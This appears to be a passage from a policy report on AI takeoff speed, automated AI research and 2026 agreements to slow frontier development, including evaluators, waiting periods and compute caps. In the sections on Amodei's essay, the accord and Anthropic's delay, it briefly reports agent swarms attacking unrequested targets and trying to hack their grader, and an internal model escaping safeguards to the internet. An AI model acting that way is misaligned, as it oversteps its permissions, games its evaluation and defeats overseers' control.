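All speeds are multiples of the pooled project's speed before automation. In the first row, dividing the field nearly eliminates the explosion in absolute terms, which cannot happen under the simpler growth equation.

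Epoch AI has argued for a value of about −0.4, based on American manufacturing, which would stop an explosion early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a value between −0.2 and 0:

- Manufacturing estimates show what happens with more workers, but they don't cover workers who get cleverer and think faster. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.
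- As algorithms get more efficient, a company can run more experiments on the same chips.
- Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power. The number of experiments near that size that the world could afford has therefore fallen, yet algorithms kept improving.

The point about shrinking experiments is the most persuasive, because it concerns AI research directly. But total computing power grew throughout those ten years, so we can't infer from them what happens when it stops growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models. Labour replaces computing power easily in the first but hardly at all in the second, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

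Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck. It defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware, where "effective" counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. At the current doubling time of 4.5 months, software improvements would take about six years to produce that increase.

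### Forecasts of takeoff speed

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed public model of takeoff. It follows a leading project through three stages. AI first automates all of the project's coding. Its "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, then improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. After that, the AI improves itself without human help.

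In this model, automating coding doesn't produce an explosion by itself, because the project runs short of computing power for experiments. In the fastest takeoffs, research taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In slower runs, the explosion dies down until the project gets more chips.

With one forecaster's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. In 2026 the project's forecasters began to include the time needed to train new models with each improved method, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very short takeoffs less likely. Training time is important because a large run can take three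 months or more, as Chan and colleagues report.

These forecasts are for a project in a divided field, with only its own share of the world's chips. A merged project would start with more chips, so by the same reasoning its takeoff would be faster. The numbers are still based largely on judgement. Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, called it the best available but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on when AGI would arrive.

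### How much research AI already does

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how useful AI would be to AI researchers, but companies now publish figures. According to Chan and colleagues, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only general direction from people in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI said in July, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months. The agents still have obvious gaps. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

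These are large changes for half a year, but they don't imply an equally large acceleration. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to remove 90% of the time. In surveys that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's figure was about four times, but such self-reported numbers are hard to interpret.

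AI is also acquiring some research taste. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations it predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. But the evidence is mixed: Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI's research ideas scored well against people's, and another that found weaknesses in AI's taste and execution.

Better research taste would weaken the argument that computing power will be a hard limit, because choosing experiments twice as well is rather like having twice the chips to run them on. That improvement would make up for halving the computers a project uses for experiments. But running a research programme for a year requires kinds of judgement beyond those needed to pick the next experiment.

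Is the feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating by itself? Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{research gain per point}\times 6.5 > 1$$

A "point" is one unit on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, and the factor of 6.5 converts improvements in algorithms into points. If the return to research is about 1, as they assumed, each extra point must make AI research about 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents.

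At a gain of 9% per point, doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, which is too little to offset how quickly ideas get harder to find. But this result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the return to research were 1.7 instead of 1, a 9% gain would be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

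They also warn about temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half the computing power. If AI makes one of them need almost no computing power but can't improve the other, overall efficiency doubles and then stalls. Different projects may get stuck on different processes. Sharing what they know would then let all of them advance again, whereas secretive projects would each have to improve their remaining process alone.

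### Fast research and slow organisations

Faster AI research doesn't have to change the rest of the world equally fast. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would need specialised materials, and both would have to comply with regulations. Organisations may also be slow to adopt tools that already work. Cunningham and colleagues note that people could keep doing research that AI can do equally well at the same cost, if adoption is slow or regulation hinders it.

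Businesses have changed slowly so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The same economists' model allows for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting equally better at most other work. AI research suits this kind of progress because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, which hospitals and courts often lack.

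If most organisations stay this slow, hospitals, courts and factories will take years to adopt what AI companies produce in months, and governments will have more time to respond than the pace of AI progress alone would suggest. They would need that time because legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan and colleagues warn. The delay offers less protection against harms that don't depend on anyone adopting AI, such as a cyberattack or a system that escapes its developer's control.

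Dividing the field also doesn't slow the feedback loop much, because the loop runs through a few companies that have strong reasons to reorganise around AI before their rivals do. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% of it 16 months later.

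## What have rival developers managed to agree on?

A company that hands its research over to AI because its rivals are doing so might prefer that they all do it more slowly. Rivals have made promises about this since 2018. They came closest to a real agreement in the autumn of 2026, when several American companies accepted some outside checks but did not agree on a common pace.

### What an agreement needs

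An agreement to slow down needs a shared view of the danger, because few companies will give up revenue to avoid something they don't believe in. Each developer must be able to check that the others are complying, and must lose more by cheating than it gains. The agreement must also include every project close to the frontier, or the projects outside it will take the lead.

Checks and penalties can partly replace each other. Let $g$ be what a company would gain by secretly breaking its word, $q$ the chance that somebody finds out, and $L$ the loss it would then suffer. Keeping its word pays if

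$$qL > g$$

If cheating is worth $2 billion and outsiders discover half of all cases, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion to deter it. If they discover 90%, about $2.2 billion is enough. But without a penalty, even perfect detection doesn't deter cheating. Bad publicity is a kind of penalty, though companies often survive it.

Most other penalties require an authority to impose them, and no authority has power over both American and Chinese projects. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact that two rival states could keep without such an authority.

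### A pact that enforces itself

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states do research that advances unpredictably. Each advance brings some benefit, but some new technologies turn out to harm both sides. The first state to reach a major milestone, called "transformative AI", gains a great deal at the other's expense. Under the pact, the state that is behind stops pursuing the dangerous technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

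Sharing knowledge with the laggard works better than paying it to stop racing, because shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree in the first place.

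The pact also depends on the size of the gap. A toy example, much simpler than Stafford and Trager's model, shows why. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to either state, and that a laggard that races also gets 10 from useful technology along the way. The leader can offer discoveries that are worth 30 to the laggard. Sharing them costs the leader 15 in lost advantage, but avoiding a race saves it 5 in accidents. If the laggard's chance of winning a race is $p$, the two sides agree when

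$$30 \ge 10+100p \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5+100p \ge 15$$

So the pact works only if the laggard has between a 10% and a 20% chance of winning. If its chance is higher, the laggard won't give it up for what the leader can offer. If its chance is lower, the leader isn't worried enough to share anything, and the laggard keeps racing for the useful technology. Both limits probably apply, because AI short of AGI already earns its developers a lot of money. If that technology were worth very little, a distant laggard might give up by itself, and no gap would be too large.

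Stafford and Trager took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was an important reason for the restraint of countries such as Egypt and Ukraine. They acknowledge that alliances also played a part, and that some critics blame civilian help for spreading weapons technology.

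That criticism would be more serious for AI. Nuclear engineers can share much about power stations without explaining how to build a bomb, but a model that is excellent at ordinary programming is also useful for AI research. The two sides would also have to measure what they exchange. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, and they find that a pact can hold despite some uncertainty about whether the other side is complying.

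Their model has only two players. A leader with four close rivals would need four pacts, and each pact would be worth less to the leader while any other rival kept racing. So fragmentation makes this kind of bargain harder, even if every pair of rivals is the right distance apart.

### Promises made before 2026

OpenAI made a one-sided version of this bargain in its April 2018 charter. It committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

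The promise bound only OpenAI, which would judge for itself whether a rival qualified. Companies seldom conclude that a competitor deserves to win more than they do. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise, although leading companies now believe they may be close to automating AI research.

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading lab paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new lab, xAI, the same year.

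That July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the members later agreed to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models. Sharing this information is useful because an attack that works on one model will often work on another, and it requires little of the members. The Forum has no power over how fast its members develop AI.

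At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more demanding commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. The signatories included xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), so the agreement covered more of the field than the Forum did.

The Seoul commitments had no penalties for companies that broke them. When the Future of Life Institute checked two years later, neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a safety framework. Companies that had published one had mostly kept their promises to test and report, but the promise to stop development did not last. In the best-known case, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause.

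### From a letter to a plan

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for tools and did not promise to slow down. Their signatures were not binding on anyone, since those who added comments did so in a personal capacity.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines commented that the letter helped to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people know something and also know that everyone else knows it. If each company privately wants to slow down but believes that its rivals don't, they may all keep racing. A public list of 1,171 names makes that mistaken belief harder to hold. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

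*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed such a design on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

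Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet deceive people or act independently in any coherent way. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, which makes extra time more valuable. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it also means companies waited for dangerous behaviour to appear before considering a slowdown.

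His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company admits a team of embedded evaluators from outside, who check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

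Amodei, who committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Rivals could hardly inspect each other this closely without seeing trade secrets, so an independent team removes one of the main practical obstacles to an agreement. In the inequality above, evaluators raise $q$, the chance of discovering a breach, but they don't raise $L$ unless somebody acts on their reports.

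### Nine hours in September

Leaders of rival developers replied to Amodei's essay on the Saturday it appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay came out at 10 a.m. in New York. About an hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through.

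These men run companies that had feuded for years, and Musk's was among those with failing safety grades, so their agreement was a real change. But only Altman made a specific commitment, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying that OpenAI would have them too. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the general direction, and nobody said how much the field should slow down. Berkowitz doubted whether the companies meant the same thing by "slow".

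For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements with China and other rivals, from the easiest to the hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test all models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which made a war less destructive but left each side its deterrent. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is much less clear how they would measure the speed of research inside a data centre.

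### A hotline with two names

The American and Chinese governments took a much smaller step two weeks later, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington. On 25 and 26 September they announced a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, as well as regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House used "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing did not. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs.

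If a swarm of American agents accidentally broke into Chinese power companies, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call over a hotline could prevent retaliation. But the hotline doesn't stop either country from building such a swarm. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the smaller steps.

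The talks continued in November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

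Keeping humans involved in military decisions resembles the easiest of the possible agreements Amodei describes, since it restricts a particular use of AI. Exchanging test methods is a start on the next easiest, which would require the tests, but it falls well short of that. Neither government has announced any agreement about the speed of AI development.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Frontier developers are to have four layers of control:

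1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it doesn't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

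The last layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would find it harder to ignore a safety team that reports to independent directors. How well this works depends largely on how independent the directors and auditors are, since companies normally choose and pay their own auditors.

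The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

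Meta's signature widened the agreement beyond the four labs whose leaders had spoken on 12 September. Nvidia's could eventually matter more, because most developers depend on its chips and it could refuse to sell to a company that broke the rules, though the accord includes no such sanction. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast companies develop AI, so a company could comply fully while automating its research as quickly as possible.

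### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, in the sequel to his September essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports what each would require. The last column of this table gives the closest existing company practice or promise.

| Principle | What the law would require | Nearest voluntary step |
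|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Anthropic publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Outside auditors under the accord |
| Embedded evaluators | Access much like an employee's at every frontier company | Anthropic has them, and OpenAI has promised to |
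| Speed limit on self-improvement | Perhaps a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve later ones | Anthropic waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry | None that companies share |

The table has fewer entries towards the bottom, where the measures require greater sacrifices from developers. The second principle would also let the government block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or even its training or internal use, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This power, which no voluntary step can supply, would create a penalty large enough to matter, because a company has far more to fear from losing the right to release its best model than from losing some goodwill.

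Amodei argued that even if most companies were completely safe, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. His argument supports rules that cover every company, and in making it he also acknowledged that the race to the top has limits.

VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for limits on the same day. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds Microsoft to the list. The requests weren't identical. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders wanted labs to prove that their safety measures worked before building smarter systems. This condition would delay a lab less than Amodei's waiting period if the proof took a week, but more if it took a year.

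The response in Washington was cooler. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks was the most prominent critic. On the night of 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by getting rules that hurt smaller competitors. A few days later Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also called the November plan regulatory capture.

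Sacks's test is whether a company will slow down alone. It can't distinguish a company that only wants to hobble its competitors from one that sincerely wants everyone to slow down but expects to be overtaken if it goes first, because neither would do it. The test would be more informative if slowing down alone didn't put a company at a disadvantage, but then nobody would need an agreement. Anthropic has partly met the challenge by delaying the training of its next model and adopting a short waiting period.

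Each rule would hurt some developers more than others. Audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. If they came to $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earned $500 million. That would be a real barrier, and lawmakers would have to exempt small developers whose models are far from the frontier. A waiting period would hurt the leader most, because it binds the company with the strongest new model first and gives its followers time to catch up. A cap on progress across the whole industry would suit the leader best, since nobody could overtake it.

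Some supporters of regulation distrust the companies too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. That seems sensible. Legislators need the companies' evidence because companies know the most about their own systems, but that doesn't mean companies should choose the thresholds.

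### Share sales

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for a slowdown. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A sceptic could say that such warnings promote the companies' products by making them seem powerful.

The prospectus is poor evidence either way. Companies put every risk they can think of into such documents, partly so that investors can't later complain they weren't warned. The companies' sacrifices are better evidence. OpenAI postponed its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but this was a smaller sacrifice than it seems because the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A general slowdown would reduce the growth that investors are paying for,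 but also the enormous cost of keeping up, so it isn't obvious whether shareholders would lose by it.

The companies may also have agreed because they feared harsher rules. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a law to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with the threat. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the agreement partly reflected political pressure and might weaken if that pressure eased.

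### When an agreement looks like a cartel

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. An agreement not to train stronger models could closely resemble such a deal, whatever its purpose. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

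Anthropic and OpenAI can each decide to admit evaluators without promising each other anything, and common safety standards are a familiar kind of industry agreement. The legal trouble starts when companies agree on a joint schedule. Antitrust law therefore obstructs the part of the plan that would slow the race, and companies can cite it sincerely or as an excuse. A statute that limited every company would avoid the problem, because they would be obeying the government rather than colluding with each other.

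### The developers outside the room

Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed the accord or joined the September statements, and Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. These companies make most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can run without going through an evaluator, a board committee or a waiting period.

Amodei accepts that this limits how far the democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects will overtake them if they give up more than their lead. He proposes protecting that lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres, guarding model weights and cracking down on distillation. American companies could then slow down without being overtaken.

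In the nuclear bargain, by contrast, the leading countries shared technology in return for restraint. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, a policy that pushes China further behind makes a pact more likely if China would otherwise be close enough to keep racing, but less likely if the gap becomes so large that the United States sees no need to offer anything. China also has little reason to join talks about the pace of development if it expects nothing in return for slowing down. Amodei would reply that an authoritarian government with the most advanced AI would be worse than having no pact. People who agree with him will accept a weaker agreement, and many would prefer no agreement to one they couldn't verify.

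### A shared warning and separate timetables

Leaders of AGI projects disagree much less about the danger than they did in about 2010, when few of them were worried. In September 2026, the heads of four leading labs all endorsed, within a single day, a warning about losing control of AI. But Mistral and the Chinese companies did not join them, and the White House is suspicious of the whole subject. Even those who agree that progress is too fast may want very different speeds.

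Developers hardly coordinate their decisions any more than before. In the twelve weeks after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic delayed a model and OpenAI delayed a share sale, but each acted alone, and neither made its timetable depend on anyone else's. The embedded evaluators are the closest thing to a common practice, but they can only observe a race and have no power to stop it.

A federal law would change this for American companies. Its prospects have improved because the Democrats, who have promised to make AI a priority, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the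 University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to vote for one, having "seen the consequences of their inaction".

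## How much time would a slowdown buy?

The time a slowdown buys depends on who takes part and what they stop doing. A federal law could slow every American company but no Chinese one, and without such a law each company can slow only itself. Even a company that takes part can postpone its next model by weeks while continuing its research almost as before.

One way to measure a slowdown is by how much later the first project anywhere reaches some dangerous level of ability. Suppose a group of projects delays itself by $d$ and is ahead of the nearest outsider by $L$. If the outsiders keep up their old pace, the world gains

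$$\min(d, L)$$

If the leading company is four weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six, it delays AGI by only four weeks, because the rival then builds it first. A company in second place doesn't delay AGI at all by pausing alone.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would wait until January, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet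 (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

Anthropic's six-week pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to the AI Futures Project's model (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because the pause holds up one training run while the rest of the company's research continues. Staff can still test new methods and get more out of existing models. If software keeps doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, training methods will improve by about 24% in six weeks, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model on the same chips than a November run would have.

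Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers will have to wait longer for the new model's help, and it is easy to underrate how much this slows them down. But even a week would be only a sixth of the nominal delay.

Amodei was thinking about Anthropic's place in a race whose leaders are only months apart when he called the delay "very substantial". If a company is three months ahead and releases its next model six weeks late, it loses half its lead in the market. The delay can therefore set Anthropic back considerably and still barely change when the world reaches dangerous AI. More progress also happens in six weeks than it used to. ABC News reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

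Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders can't tell yet, but the security work would be useful either way, because Anthropic would lose far more than six weeks of its lead if someone stole the weights.

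### Why research continues during a waiting period

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every American frontier company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency extend the wait.

A 60-day wait doesn't stop research for 60 days. It works like this:

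1. A company finishes training a new model, B, which is better than its current model, A.
2. The company may test B for safety, but it can't yet put B to work on capabilities research.
3. Its AI agents carry on with A, which was the company's best model until B came along. The human researchers and the experiments carry on too.
4. When the wait ends, B takes over and research speeds up. The company has lost only the extra help that B would have given during the wait.

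Let $w$ be the length of the wait and $g$ the factor by which the new model speeds up research. If the company takes longer than $w$ to produce each model, each wait costs it

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

| Speed-up from each new model | Lost per model, 14-day wait | Lost per model, 60-day wait | Lost per model, 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8 days |
| 25% | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
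| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

These losses add up over many models, and they grow as a takeoff speeds up. If a company produces a better model every 20 days, a 60-day wait keeps it three models behind. If each model speeds up research by 25%, the company's research would then run at about half the speed it would reach without the wait. So the wait has little effect at first and the most effect when the feedback loop is running fastest, which is roughly what you would want.

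### How much the waits would delay AI

Lifland reports the AI Futures model's predictions for waiting periods that start in January 2027. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same project's latest takeoff model through to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
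| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The first two rows are Lifland's medians, which have wide uncertainty around them, and the last is Gould and Bostock's. The delay grows down the table because later milestones come after more models, each with its own wait. Most of the gap between "two months" and "126 days" comes from measuring the delay to different milestones. For white-collar work, Lifland's range of 3.5 to 5 months includes 126 days. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. If that project has misjudged how much AI speeds up research, all six numbers are wrong.

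Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait produces 126 days of delay, only 3.4 times as much as a 14-day wait, even though it is 4.3 times as long. At that rate, a year's delay would take a wait of about six months, and probably longer if the returns keep diminishing. They conclude that Amodei's proposals, as they stand, would not provide the extra year or two he argued for in September.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) made a simpler estimate. He supposed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, so waiting 14 days at each generation would buy 84 days. This assumes that no progress happens during each wait, which he knew was generous. If each generation speeds up research by 25%, the formula above gives 17 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days lies between the two.

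Lifland's assumptions were generous as well, because the modelled wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the rule counted them together. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that does, covering any model substantially better than the last one to complete its wait. To start the wait, the developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so it couldn't test one model and then use another.

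This proposal lets training continue during the wait because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. A ban would also let better methods pile up unused, so the next model would make a bigger jump when training resumed. Anthropic's pretraining delay has the same drawback.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the clock to start only when the company releases the model to the public (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). Patel argues that using a powerful model to build its successor is more dangerous than releasing it, so a company that is afraid to release a model shouldn't use it to build the next one. His rule would also make it hard for a project to build a secret lead by keeping its best models for its own research. But it could let rivals learn from each model sooner, and give anyone who wanted to misuse it earlier access. AdamYedidia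 supports the change but doubts that an uneventful public release is much evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research.

### Capping the computers used for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that governments instead limit the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Under a 20% cap on capabilities research, the share for customers rises to 51%, and safety research and misuse monitoring also get more. The company can keep all its chips in use and may even earn more for a while, so a cap is less painful than a pause.

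Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar delay. If a company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, 15% of its stock will equal today's 66% in about 15 months. Because a fixed percentage allows more computing power as the stock grows, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the computing power available for research constant.

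Caps work sooner than waiting periods. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, cutting the share of computing power spent on AI R&D from 66% to 15% immediately slows research to 48% of its previous speed, whereas a waiting period has no effect until there is a new model to hold back. But waiting periods have a more lasting effect when AI is doing most of the research. They also delay the point at which a model can sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever is easier to get.

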